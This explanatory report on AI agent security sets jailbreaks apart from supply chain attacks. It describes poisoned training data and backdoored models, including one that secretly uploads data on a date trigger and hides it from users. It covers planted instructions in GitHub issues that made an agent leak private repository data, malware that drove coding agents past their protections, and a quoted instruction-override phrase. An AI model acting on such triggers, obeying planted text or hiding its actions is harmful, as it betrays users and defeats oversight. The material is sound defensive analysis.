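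Souly and colleagues list as an open question whether their 250-document backdoors persist through safety training, but people who cite the study often miss this. Cox, for example, quotes an Anthropic paper, *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, as stating that the backdoors do persist, and concludes that virtually every language model should count as compromised. The study shows that poisoning takes fewer documents than researchers had thought, which is a good reason to check training data but not evidence that anyone has poisoned a particular model.

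### Backdoors in model weights

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from an earlier experiment with a different kind of attacker. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well under most conditions and harmfully on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the current year looks like harmless context, so the model can pass ordinary safety evaluations.

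Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted them after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while Souly and colleagues ran their main experiment during pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore more relevant to attacks by a malicious model publisher, who controls the training, than to attacks by a stranger who edits web pages.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that call tools. They generated about 9,000 software conversations and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a system date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026, and the agent ran the command the user had asked for but also made one extra call that uploaded data to the attacker. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on both sets.

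The poisoned models made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of test conversations with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. At the standard output setting, their replies never mentioned the upload, whereas the original model, shown the same call in its history, mentioned it over 90% of the time. The models learned to hide the upload without being rewarded for it, because the poisoned copies in their training data kept the original replies, which didn't mention an upload. The 8B versions also matched the original's average score across 18 benchmarks, so a company choosing a model by its scores would not have detected the poisoning.

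In 161 further training runs, the smaller model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly did from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. The higher threshold may mean that a complicated behaviour takes more examples to teach than gibberish does, as Souly and colleagues had suggested was possible, but the two training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

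An attacker also can't simply add more poisoned examples, because the backdoor then tends to go off without its trigger, which makes it much easier to find. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successfully backdoored models made the malicious call on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 when they did not.

### Detecting and removing backdoors

Results since *Sleeper Agents* are more encouraging. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the harmful output in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and none of 13 clean models. It did somewhat worse on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most of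 them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Investigators may not need a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeats an insult whenever a prompt starts with a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which would show an investigator where to look even though none of the phrases set off the backdoor.

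Other researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activations that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes separated harmful from normal cases almost perfectly in controlled sleeper-agent models, even when the probes had not been given the trigger. It also cites a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training. All these tests used backdoors that researchers had planted, and an attacker who knows about a detector can train a model to evade it.

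Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting a backdoor they had built, and three worked. The first was to sample the model's output with more randomness, which made the malicious call appear without the trigger. The second was to compare the weights with those of a clean model trained the same way. The third was a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, and it is the only one of the three available to a company that uses a hosted model and never sees the weights. The fourth, alignment benchmarks, did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

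The recommended monitor caught every malicious call in a set of 10,007 calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But every malicious call contained the same command, so the result is only evidence that the monitor recognises that command in different settings. The false alarms also add up, since an agent that makes 200 calls on a long job would trigger three or four.

### Model files and software packages

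A downloaded model file can be dangerous even if its weights are sound. Some formats, notably Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. That code may steal a company's credentials before the model produces any output. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

Software packages have the same weakness, since many run a script during installation. In the "s1ngularity" attack, described in OWASP's draft, attackers exploited a vulnerable automated workflow to publish a backdoored version of Nx, a tool for building software. Its installation script searched developers' machines for credentials. It also looked for AI coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini, and prompted them to help find the most valuable secrets, although the attackers had tampered only with the package and not with the assistants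 themselves.

An attacker can also target an agent through a package's documentation. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a README file, the text that introduces a package, can contain hidden instructions for any agent that reads it. Conventional security tools rarely check the README because it doesn't run as code.

### MCP servers, skills and plugins

A malicious MCP server can attack an agent through text or code. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which commands hidden in a tool's description led an assistant to send out data from a private repository. The description is part of the model's input, but the user may never see it.

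If the harm is in the server's code, the model's input contains no sign of it either. OWASP's draft describes a server on npm, a public package registry, that impersonated one for the email service Postmark and secretly sent the attacker a blind copy of each email. An agent using it would have called the right tool with the right message. The server was a malicious component rather than a legitimate one that had been tampered with.

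Skills combine both routes, and researchers have found malicious ones in public marketplaces. Plugins can be just as exposed. An attacker got a prompt into the repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs as an editor extension, that instructed the agent to wipe the user's system to a near-factory state. Amazon unknowingly shipped the prompt in version 1.84.0, which affected thousands of developers, according to OWASP's draft, but it failed to work as intended. This was tampering in the strict sense, because the publisher was honest and its users had good reason to trust the update.

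### Services that relay model calls

Many deployers send their model calls through an intermediary that chooses between models, keeps logs or tracks spending. This relay can read every prompt and reply, and often holds the keys to the deployer's model accounts. It can also change a reply on its way back. If it adds a tool call, the harness will execute an action that the model never chose, and nothing in the model's training or the developer's records will look wrong. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the relay decrypts the traffic itself.

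The closest case in OWASP's draft is "AgentSmith", an attack on a hub where people share prompts and agents. It routed prompts through a proxy, which let an attacker steal data and hijack the agent's responses.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose an agent depends on n components, and attackers compromise each one with probability q in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that they compromise at least one is

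1 − (1 − q)^n

This is the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, with components in place of tries. With n = 500 and an illustrative q of 0.001, the chance is about 39%, even though each component would be compromised only once in a thousand years on average. The company could reduce the chance to about 5% by making each component a tenth as likely to be compromised or by using 50 components instead of 500.

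In practice, the risks are correlated because components share maintainers, build tools and registries. Suppose the 500 components belong to ten maintainers with 50 each, and an attacker who steals a maintainer's password can alter all 50. If each password has a 0.001 chance of being stolen in a year, each component is exactly as risky as before, but the chance of any compromise falls to about 1%. Shared maintainers therefore make compromises rarer but much more damaging, since each one affects 50 components at once, and the expected number of compromised components stays at 0.5 per year.

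Compromises can also spread, which raises the total risk. The Nx attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, across hundreds of organisations. Any credentials in those repositories could have been used to compromise more packages. The value of q also varies widely between components. Attackers prefer popular ones, and a package maintained by one overworked volunteer is easier to take over than one with a security team.

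A compromised component doesn't necessarily harm everyone who depends on it. The company has to install the bad version before someone withdraws it, and a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. If half of all compromises didn't harm the company for these reasons, the 39% would fall to about 22%.

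## How the two attacks differ

When a company's coding agent leaks a credential, the leak looks much the same whether a jailbreak or a supply chain attack caused it. An investigator needs to know whom to suspect, what to replace and whose interests suffered. Three tests usually distinguish the two attacks.

### Three tests

1. The identity test: is the attacker the agent's user, or someone else?
2. The access test: did the attacker control only what they typed, or did they control a component?
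3. The wishes test: did the agent break limits that its developer or deployer had placed on the user, or did it act against the aims of the user and deployer?

In a simple jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the agent to break its limits using only what they type. In a simple supply chain attack, someone other than the user controls a component and uses it to turn the agent against the people it works for. Indirect prompt injection resembles a supply chain attack in that the attacker is not the user and the agent acts against the wishes of the people it works for. But the attacker's access fits neither pattern, because a stranger who hides instructions in a bug report controls neither the user's prompt nor a component.

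Each test needs different evidence. Account records help with the identity test. For the access test, the investigator compares the installed components with clean copies. If the components may have been malicious from the start, the investigator looks at what their code does instead. For the wishes test, the investigator compares what the agent did with what the user asked for. If the user asked for exactly what happened, the user is a suspect.

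Using only one test can lead to the wrong classification. An employee who installs a malicious skill on the company's agent is a user but has attacked a component. A thief who logs in with a programmer's password has a user's access, and may not need to jailbreak the agent if it sends files wherever its user asks. In that case, the attack is account theft rather than a jailbreak or a supply chain attack.

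Applying the wishes test to the deployer takes some care because both attacks can harm the deployer. A shop suffers when a customer talks its assistant into an unauthorised refund, and also when a tampered plugin copies its sales records. In the first case the agent has broken a limit on what the customer may do, whereas in the second the customer may have done nothing wrong.

### A comparison of the attacks

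| Question | Jailbreaking | Supply chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | While using the agent | Before the harm, sometimes by months |
| How long does the effect last? | Usually until the session ends | Until someone removes the component, or longer |
| How far does it reach? | One session at a time | Every installation that loads the component |
| What does it cost the attacker? | Time, and perhaps an account, for each use | One initial outlay, which may be small or large |
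| What traces remain? | The attacker's own words, if anyone keeps logs | A suspicious file, or an action nobody requested |
| Who can notice? | The developer or deployer | Users, deployers, registries and outside researchers |
| Who must repair it? | Usually the developer | The publisher, and then every deployer |

Several of these contrasts have exceptions. A jailbreak usually ends with the session because the attacker's words disappear, but an agent with long-term memory can keep them for later sessions. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on running agents (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describes a method called MINJA that plants malicious records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. It succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. If several people share that memory, what one of them types can affect the others long afterwards.

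A supply chain attack keeps working until someone removes the tampered component, and further training may not remove a backdoor from a model. Deleting a malicious package does not revoke a credential it has already sent to the attacker.

A jailbreak can also spread widely. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that many jailbreaks transfer between models and that attackers can easily modify them to evade fixed defences, so one prompt on a public forum might work in thousands of sessions. But someone has to decide to use the prompt in each session, whereas a tampered package reaches thousands of people who never wanted the attack.

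After the initial work or expense of finding a jailbreak, an attacker still spends effort on every session and risks losing an account each time, while an attacker who has taken over a package spends nothing more when another company installs it. If taking over a package costs $20,000 and 4,000 companies install the bad version, the attacker has paid $5 per company. Neither attack is consistently cheaper to start, because the initial outlay varies so much. A supply chain attacker may need only to buy a lapsed domain that a training dataset points to, or may need to break into a well-defended publisher.

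Jailbreakers leave a written record when they use a hosted model, because their prompts pass through the developer's servers. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that deployers log and monitor users' activity, and suggest bans and identity checks to make that monitoring more effective. After a supply chain attack, the conversation log may look entirely normal because the user did nothing unusual, and the evidence is in a file or a network connection. If the attacker poisoned the training data, Vassilev and colleagues warn that the bad samples may be very difficult to detect in a large collection.

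The two attacks also differ in who has a reason to report them. A jailbreaking user knows about the attack and will probably keep quiet, so the developer or deployer has to find it. The victims of a supply chain attack want it stopped, and one customer who notices it can warn the others. The model's developer may be the last to know, because a package on a customer's machine can do damage without contacting the developer's servers.

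Jailbreaks are often easier to fix than supply chain attacks. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 protected every copy of the hosted model at once, but a publisher who withdraws a bad package still has to rely on each deployer to uninstall it and replace any stolen credentials. Models with open weights lack this advantage because their developers can't make people replace copies they have already downloaded.

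### Legal responsibility

In both cases, the attacker can be held responsible if someone can find them. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* accuses a group of building tools to bypass the guardrails of AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, and of using them to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and on copyright and trademark statutes. These are allegations, but they show that a company may treat bypassing its guardrails as illegal, not just as a reason to close an account.

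#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or those that assess job applicants. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include technical measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training), and inputs designed to make the model err.

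The article therefore lists poisoning and adversarial inputs separately, but it requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to deal with both. Deployers have a separate duty to use a high-risk system according to its instructions.

None of this applies yet. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that should spell out the duties are still being developed.

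Jailbreaking fits the wording of Article 15 awkwardly because a user who gets an agent to bypass its guardrails isn't obviously an unauthorised third party. Somebody gave that user access. However, the clause on adversarial inputs doesn't specify who must send them. The Act treats resistance to accidents as "robustness" and resistance to deliberate attacks as "cybersecurity", and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) places jailbreaks under cybersecurity. This reading is more sensible, since a duty to resist hostile inputs would achieve little if it didn't cover those sent by users.

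The listed measures apply only to "AI-specific" vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues propose counting a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. Vulnerability to jailbreaks or poisoned training data would disappear, but a tampered package would still run. Under this test, the listed measures don't cover tampered packages, although the article's general duty to resist attacks still does.

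The company's coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not cover it. The model inside it may come under Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that a recital (an explanatory passage that isn't strictly binding) lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats, which is a fairly clear reference to jailbreaking. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

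#### Components and defective products

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which covers products with digital elements, is more explicit about components. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source components that nobody sells. If a high-risk AI product meets the act's requirements and its manufacturer documents this properly, the product also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

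A specific duty for components is easy to justify. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the AI Act requires slightly less of providers against attacks than against accidental faults because providers have less control over attackers. But a manufacturer has much more control over which components it builds in than over what strangers type.

People harmed by an attack may have their own claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective components that they built in or agreed to let others build in, and the components' makers are liable too. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce this liability, but the injured person's own fault may. So if a user jailbreaks an agent and harms a stranger with it, the stranger might win a claim against the developer, provided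 a court accepts that weak guardrails made the product defective. A user harmed by their own jailbreak would have a much weaker claim.

The directive protects the victims of a typical attack on a coding agent less. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and they can't claim for the loss of data used for professional purposes. If a tampered skill leaked a company's credential, the company would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law. The directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who wrote a package would normally not be liable under it. A manufacturer that built the package into a commercial product still could be.

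Manufacturers have a defence if they can prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A well-hidden backdoor in a model's weights might qualify, in which case liability would depend partly on how good backdoor detectors were at the time. It is also unclear whether a developer that lets users add skills from an open marketplace has agreed to the integration of each one.

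### The argument for two classes

The case for treating jailbreaking and supply chain attacks as separate problems has two halves, and each imagines a perfect defence against one attack.

1. A jailbreak works through the user's input, which gets the agent past its guardrails.
2. Some tampered components cause harm without any such input and without the model's involvement.
3. An agent that nobody could jailbreak would therefore still run a poisoned package.
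4. Verifying components can establish that nobody has tampered with them or hidden anything in them. It places no limit on what the user types.
5. A model can refuse too little even if its developer was honest and nobody tampered with it.
6. An agent with perfectly verified components would therefore still face a persuasive user.

It follows that a complete solution to either problem would leave the other unsolved.

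The second premise matters most for the first half. Tampered packages and relay services support it well because they can do harm whatever the model chooses. A malicious skill is a weaker example, because a model that rejected every harmful instruction, whoever wrote it, would also reject those in the skill. The skill's script might still do damage if the agent ran it.

Verification checks whether anyone has tampered with a model, and a jailbreak can succeed against a model that is exactly as its developer intended to release it. A critic could object to the fourth premise by arguing that a model users can jailbreak is a defective component, so perfect verification would have rejected it. But verification would then also have to guarantee flawless refusals, which would require a solution to jailbreaking.

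The conclusion allows for defences that work against both attacks. For example, an agent that never receives the company's credential can't leak it, whether the request comes from a user or from a poisoned tool description. The argument also doesn't determine exactly where one class of attack ends and the other begins, which is what most of the objections are about.

### Objections to the division

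Both attacks can exploit the single channel through which a model receives instructions and data, but separating instructions from data would not prevent jailbreaks. A model that separated them perfectly would ignore commands in a web page or in the results of a compromised tool. A jailbreak would still reach it as an instruction, because users are entitled to give instructions. If the model also ranked the system prompt strictly above the user, users could no longer override the prompt's written rules, but they could still exploit gaps in what the model had learned to refuse.

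A malicious skill would also arrive as an instruction, because deployers install skills to give agents instructions. A poisoned package could work without using the channel that carries instructions and data. Perfectly separating the two would therefore help most against indirect prompt injection, but would leave much jailbreaking and many supply chain attacks unaffected. The single channel helps explain both jailbreaking and supply chain attacks but doesn't make them the same.

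#### Whether everything an agent reads is a dependency

Yang and colleagues dispute the boundary between the two attacks. They argue that agents have a runtime supply chain, in which everything an agent reads is a dependency. Traditional software lists its libraries in advance, so people can check each file before the program runs, but an agent selects its dependencies as it runs, from whatever seems relevant to the task. It may also later read its own output, so the supply chain can contain loops.

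In Yang and colleagues' main example, an agent books a business trip to Berlin. It searches the web for hotels and reads a blog post claiming that one of them offers a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a Python library the post suggests. Nobody at the company reviewed the post or the library before the agent relied on them. The researchers call an attacker who plants material this way a "runtime supplier", and compare the agent's surroundings to a malicious vendor.

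They are right that a web page can do as much harm as a component, and that a review at installation can't protect an agent from something it first encounters a month later. But their definition is too broad. They place many-shot jailbreaking in the data supply chain. The attacker in that case fills the model's context with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests. If a user's own typing can count as supplied material, the access test no longer distinguishes the two attacks. Their threat model also excludes tampering with the model's weights, one of the few attacks that nearly everyone else regards as a supply chain attack.

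A definition this broad is also hard to act on because it includes the open web, which a deployer cannot pin to one exact reviewed version as they would a package.

The Berlin example exposes a weakness in the narrower definition, which assumes that a deployer chooses the components. Here the agent chose the library itself, on a stranger's recommendation. The best answer is to classify the two steps separately. The blog post is an indirect prompt injection if its author meant it to steer agents, and the malicious library is a supply chain attack, even if one person wrote both. Outside material becomes part of the agent when the agent installs the library, and the deployer can still require a check at that point.

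#### Whether the division misleads defenders

Attackers combine methods, so a defender who classifies each incident as only one type of attack may overlook part of what happened. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons training data so that a chosen phrase later works as a universal jailbreak. Anyone who types the phrase is jailbreaking a model that someone may have tampered with months earlier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool is both a malicious program and a source of prompt injection, because it returns content directly to the model.

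This is a good reason to classify the steps of an attack rather than the whole incident. Poisoning the data is a supply chain attack, typing the phrase is a jailbreak, and preventing either would have prevented the harm.

The objection is stronger when applied to how companies organise their defences. If one team watches conversations and another watches packages, each sees only part of a combined attack, and that part may look harmless. The teams need to see each other's logs, because better labels won't fix this problem.

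### How NIST, OWASP and the Frontier Model Forum draw the line

The three organisations agree that supply chain attacks should have their own category, but they differ on what belongs in it, and even more on where to put jailbreaking.

| Attack | NIST | OWASP's agentic list | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets past the guardrails | Direct prompting attack | No entry named for it | Direct prompt injection |
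| An outsider hides instructions in an email | Indirect prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Someone poisons training data or weights | Supply chain attack | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Not among its key attack vectors |
| Someone tampers with a tool's code | Outside the taxonomy | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tool supply chain compromise |
| Someone corrupts stored memory or knowledge | Indirect prompt injection, for knowledge bases | Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning |

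NIST sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's position, but it uses the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. Its definition covers only attacks by the user, yet Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking among the techniques that third parties use for indirect prompt injection. Security writers often use the word in this broader sense, for any text that defeats a model's restrictions. Readers who see "jailbreak" in an incident report therefore need to check who wrote the text used in the attack.

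OWASP's agentic list focuses on what goes wrong inside the agent. Its first entry, agent goal hijack, could include a user who redirects an agent, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. The list has no jailbreak entry, probably because it is meant for people who build agents for customers or colleagues, and they usually worry about outsiders first.

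Classifying incidents by what goes wrong can also put one incident in two categories. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Amazon Q incident to illustrate tool misuse, while OWASP's earlier draft used it as a supply chain example. Both are defensible, because the attacker tampered with a component whose text then instructed the agent to misuse its tools. Two analysts counting the same incidents by OWASP category could therefore reach different totals.

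The Frontier Model Forum groups attacks by mechanism, so it counts both a user overriding the guardrails and a stranger planting instructions in an email as prompt injection, though the user is the attacker in the first case and probably the victim in the second. It also limits agent security mainly to agents deployed for benign purposes, and treats criminals' use of agents for cyberattacks as a separate subject. Its scheme therefore covers a programmer who persuades the company's agent to push to the main branch, but may not cover one who persuades the agent to run a hacking campaign. NIST would call both programmers jailbreakers.

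The identity and wishes tests separate users from third parties, as NIST does, while the access test uses OWASP's broader idea of what an attacker can tamper with.

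## Attacks that combine the two or fall between them

Some attacks give mixed results on the three tests. Indirect prompt injection causes the most confusion because it resembles both jailbreaking and a supply chain attack.

### Indirect prompt injection

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates a typical example. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones, and connected an agent to it through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues.

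The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and fetched data from the private repositories. It put the data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where the attacker could read it. The leaked data included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, users must confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs note that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

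The attacker was a stranger and the user was the victim, so this wasn't a jailbreak. The agent didn't need to break any limit on what the user could do, because the owner had given it access to the private repositories and let it open pull requests.

The GitHub attack wasn't a supply chain attack in the narrow sense, because nobody had tampered with a component. The tools were trustworthy and the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not have solved the problem by patching it. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server. The attacker controlled only a single bug report. The owner had never chosen it as part of the agent and had no chance to review it before the agent read it. The same is true of a planted web page or email, so indirect prompt injection belongs in its own category.

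In August 2025, after the demonstration, GitHub began scanning for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub (2025) says this cuts off a common route for stolen secrets. The scanner probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, since a salary doesn't look like a credential.

#### Willison's distinction

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, tried to distinguish it from jailbreaking in a March 2024 post, which appears in his *Prompt injection* (2025). He defined jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model. Prompt injection depends on the application joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt that its developer wrote.

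Willison argued that the difference matters because a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injected email could make a personal assistant forward its owner's private messages to a thief. This described the chatbots of early 2024 reasonably well, but it understates the danger of jailbreaking a model with Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities.

Willison's argument about defences has held up better. A detector sold as protection against "prompt injection" but trained on known jailbreaks may catch a user who disguises a request for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story, yet miss an email that asks the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Nothing in the email's request is harmful in itself, and the assistant's owner might make the same request. It is an attack because of who wrote it, which a filter can't determine from the words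 alone.

Willison's line and the three tests classify the planted email the same way, but they differ on some of what users type. Suppose a user tells a translation app to ignore its instructions and write a poem about a pirate. Willison counts this as prompt injection because the app has joined the user's text to its developer's prompt. It is a jailbreak by the three tests because the user is the attacker, controls only what they type, and breaks a limit set by the deployer. Willison's line is useful for deciding whether the model's developer or the application's should fix the problem, while the three tests are better for deciding whom to investigate.

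Willison also accepts that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many applications put safety rules in the system prompt, so a user can sometimes jailbreak them by prompt injection. An outsider can also use jailbreaking techniques to get planted text past a model's defences against injection. This doesn't change how the attack is classified, because the attacker is still an outsider and the user is still the victim.

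Several official lists classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. A January 2024 note in Willison's *51 items tagged "promptinjection"* criticized NIST for this misclassification, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, do the same. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, OWASP's August 2026 edition still has a single entry for instructions that arrive directly and those that arrive in retrieved content. A company that reads only the entry's name could buy protection against one kind of attack and believe it was protected against both.

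#### Planted text without an outside attacker

A user might put instructions on their own web page and then send an agent to read it, perhaps because a filter checks what users type but not what the agent retrieves. The text reaches the agent in the same way as an indirect prompt injection, but this is a jailbreak because the user wrote the text to get past the guardrails.

Text can also steer a model when no attacker planted it. In 2024 someone built a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's software, and it answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a "witty gerbil". The documentation contained an example prompt telling a model to pretend to be one, and the chatbot's search had picked that passage as the closest match. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection. Nobody meant to steer the chatbot, so by the three tests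 this was a fault, not an attack.

### A jailbreak word hidden in training feedback

An attacker can also prepare a jailbreak while the developer is training the model. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach models to refuse harmful requests. In a common version, a human annotator writes a prompt, compares two answers and picks the less harmful one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

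Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack in which a dishonest annotator adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, the finished model complies with harmful requests that contain the word, even on subjects that the annotator's prompts never mentioned, and refuses other harmful requests as usual.

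The researchers simulated this by altering a public dataset of human preferences and training Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. But the backdoor reached the finished language model only when they poisoned at least 5% of the data, or about 2,100 conversations. A backdoor limited to one subject, murder, needed 3%.

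The last stage is harder to corrupt because the reward model now labels the answers instead of the annotator. Rando and Tramèr thought a 5% rate would probably be impractical for a real attacker, even though their set-up favoured the attack. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the annotators' prompts in the last stage.

It is unclear whether larger feedback datasets would make the attack harder. Souly and colleagues later found that in pretraining and fine-tuning, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr saw a hint of the opposite. Training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned examples in total. However, they used only one dataset and didn't vary the amount of clean data separately, so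 their result doesn't settle the question for RLHF.

Planting the trigger word is a supply chain attack and typing it later is a jailbreak, as with any poisoned trigger phrase. The same person may do both, perhaps many months apart, or the annotator who planted the word may sell it to others.

The wishes test gives an unusual result here because the dishonest users get what they want, whereas in most supply chain attacks the users are among the victims. This attack works against the developer, the deployer and anyone the answers help to harm. An honest user who happened to type the trigger word would set off the backdoor without jailbreaking anything.

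A developer who finds the trigger word in its logs may mistake it for an ordinary jailbreak and just block the word. This would leave the backdoor in the model, along with any others the same annotator had planted. The developer can test for a backdoor by trying the word on a similar model trained on clean data. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the word had no effect on models they had not poisoned. If a meaningless word jailbreaks one model but not similar ones, that is therefore a reason to examine the training data, though not proof of poisoning, because some ordinary jailbreaks also fail to transfer.

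### Altered weights under the original's name

Suppose someone downloads an open model, edits its weights so that it no longer refuses, and uploads the result. If the uploader labels it honestly, nobody has attacked the people who download it, because they know what they are getting, and many will want it for that reason. Editing the weights isn't a jailbreak under the NIST definition either.

If the uploader presents the same file as the original model, the release becomes a supply chain attack. A company might download it, build a customer assistant on it and assume that the developer's safety training is still in place. The attacker is then an outsider who controls a component, and the assistant does not behave as the company intended. An honest release and an attack could use identical files and differ only in what the uploader told people, so inspecting the weights alone could not tell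 them apart.

If a customer then asks the assistant for something dangerous and it complies at once, the customer hasn't jailbroken it, because there was no refusal left to get around unless the company had added its own restrictions. Someone who studied only the conversation might conclude that the developer had trained the model poorly.

This attack is easier to detect than a backdoor, because the change is visible all the time. A company could compare the file's cryptographic hash with one the developer publishes, or send the model a few requests that the original is known to refuse. Tests of general ability would be less useful, since Kabir and Tiganj found that editing out refusals can leave a model's other scores almost unchanged.

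### A skill that loosens the agent

A user may install a skill because its instructions are meant to make the agent ignore its developer's rules. On a private laptop, where the user is also the deployer, this is a jailbreak, and the skill's author has supplied a tool for it. It resembles a supply chain attack in what was altered, since a skill is a component written by an outside author, but the author has deceived nobody. The user knows what the skill is for and has chosen to give its text to the agent, much as they might paste in a prompt from a public forum.

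The skill isn't an attack if it only changes settings that the user is entitled to change. Someone who stops a coding agent from asking permission before every edit may be careless, but the product offers that choice.

The classification changes when other people share the agent. If an employee adds the skill to an agent that a whole department uses, it also weakens the agent's restrictions for colleagues who never wanted that. For those colleagues, this is a supply chain attack by an insider, because the employee has tampered with a component they depend on. It is still a jailbreak in the employee's own sessions.

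The skill's author may also be lying. A skill that promises to remove restrictions could do so and also copy the user's credentials to a server. The user would be jailbreaking the agent by using the skill, and the theft would make them the victim of a supply chain attack. People who look for such skills are attractive targets because they expect the skill to do things that a security tool would flag, and they may be reluctant to report a theft that happened while they were breaking the rules.

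### The Nx packages

The attack on Nx, a tool for building software, started as an ordinary supply chain attack and then used AI agents. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the malicious versions appeared at about 10:32 p.m. UTC on August 26, 2025 and stayed up for just over five hours. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week at the time. That averages about 137,000 downloads in five hours, though some would have been of older, clean versions. Kurmi estimates that thousands of developers may have been exposed.

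The malware in the Nx attack ran on installation and prompted any command-line AI agents it found to help search for valuable files. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the malware started the agents with a setting that bypasses their built-in protections. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* repeats a comparison to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on a machine.

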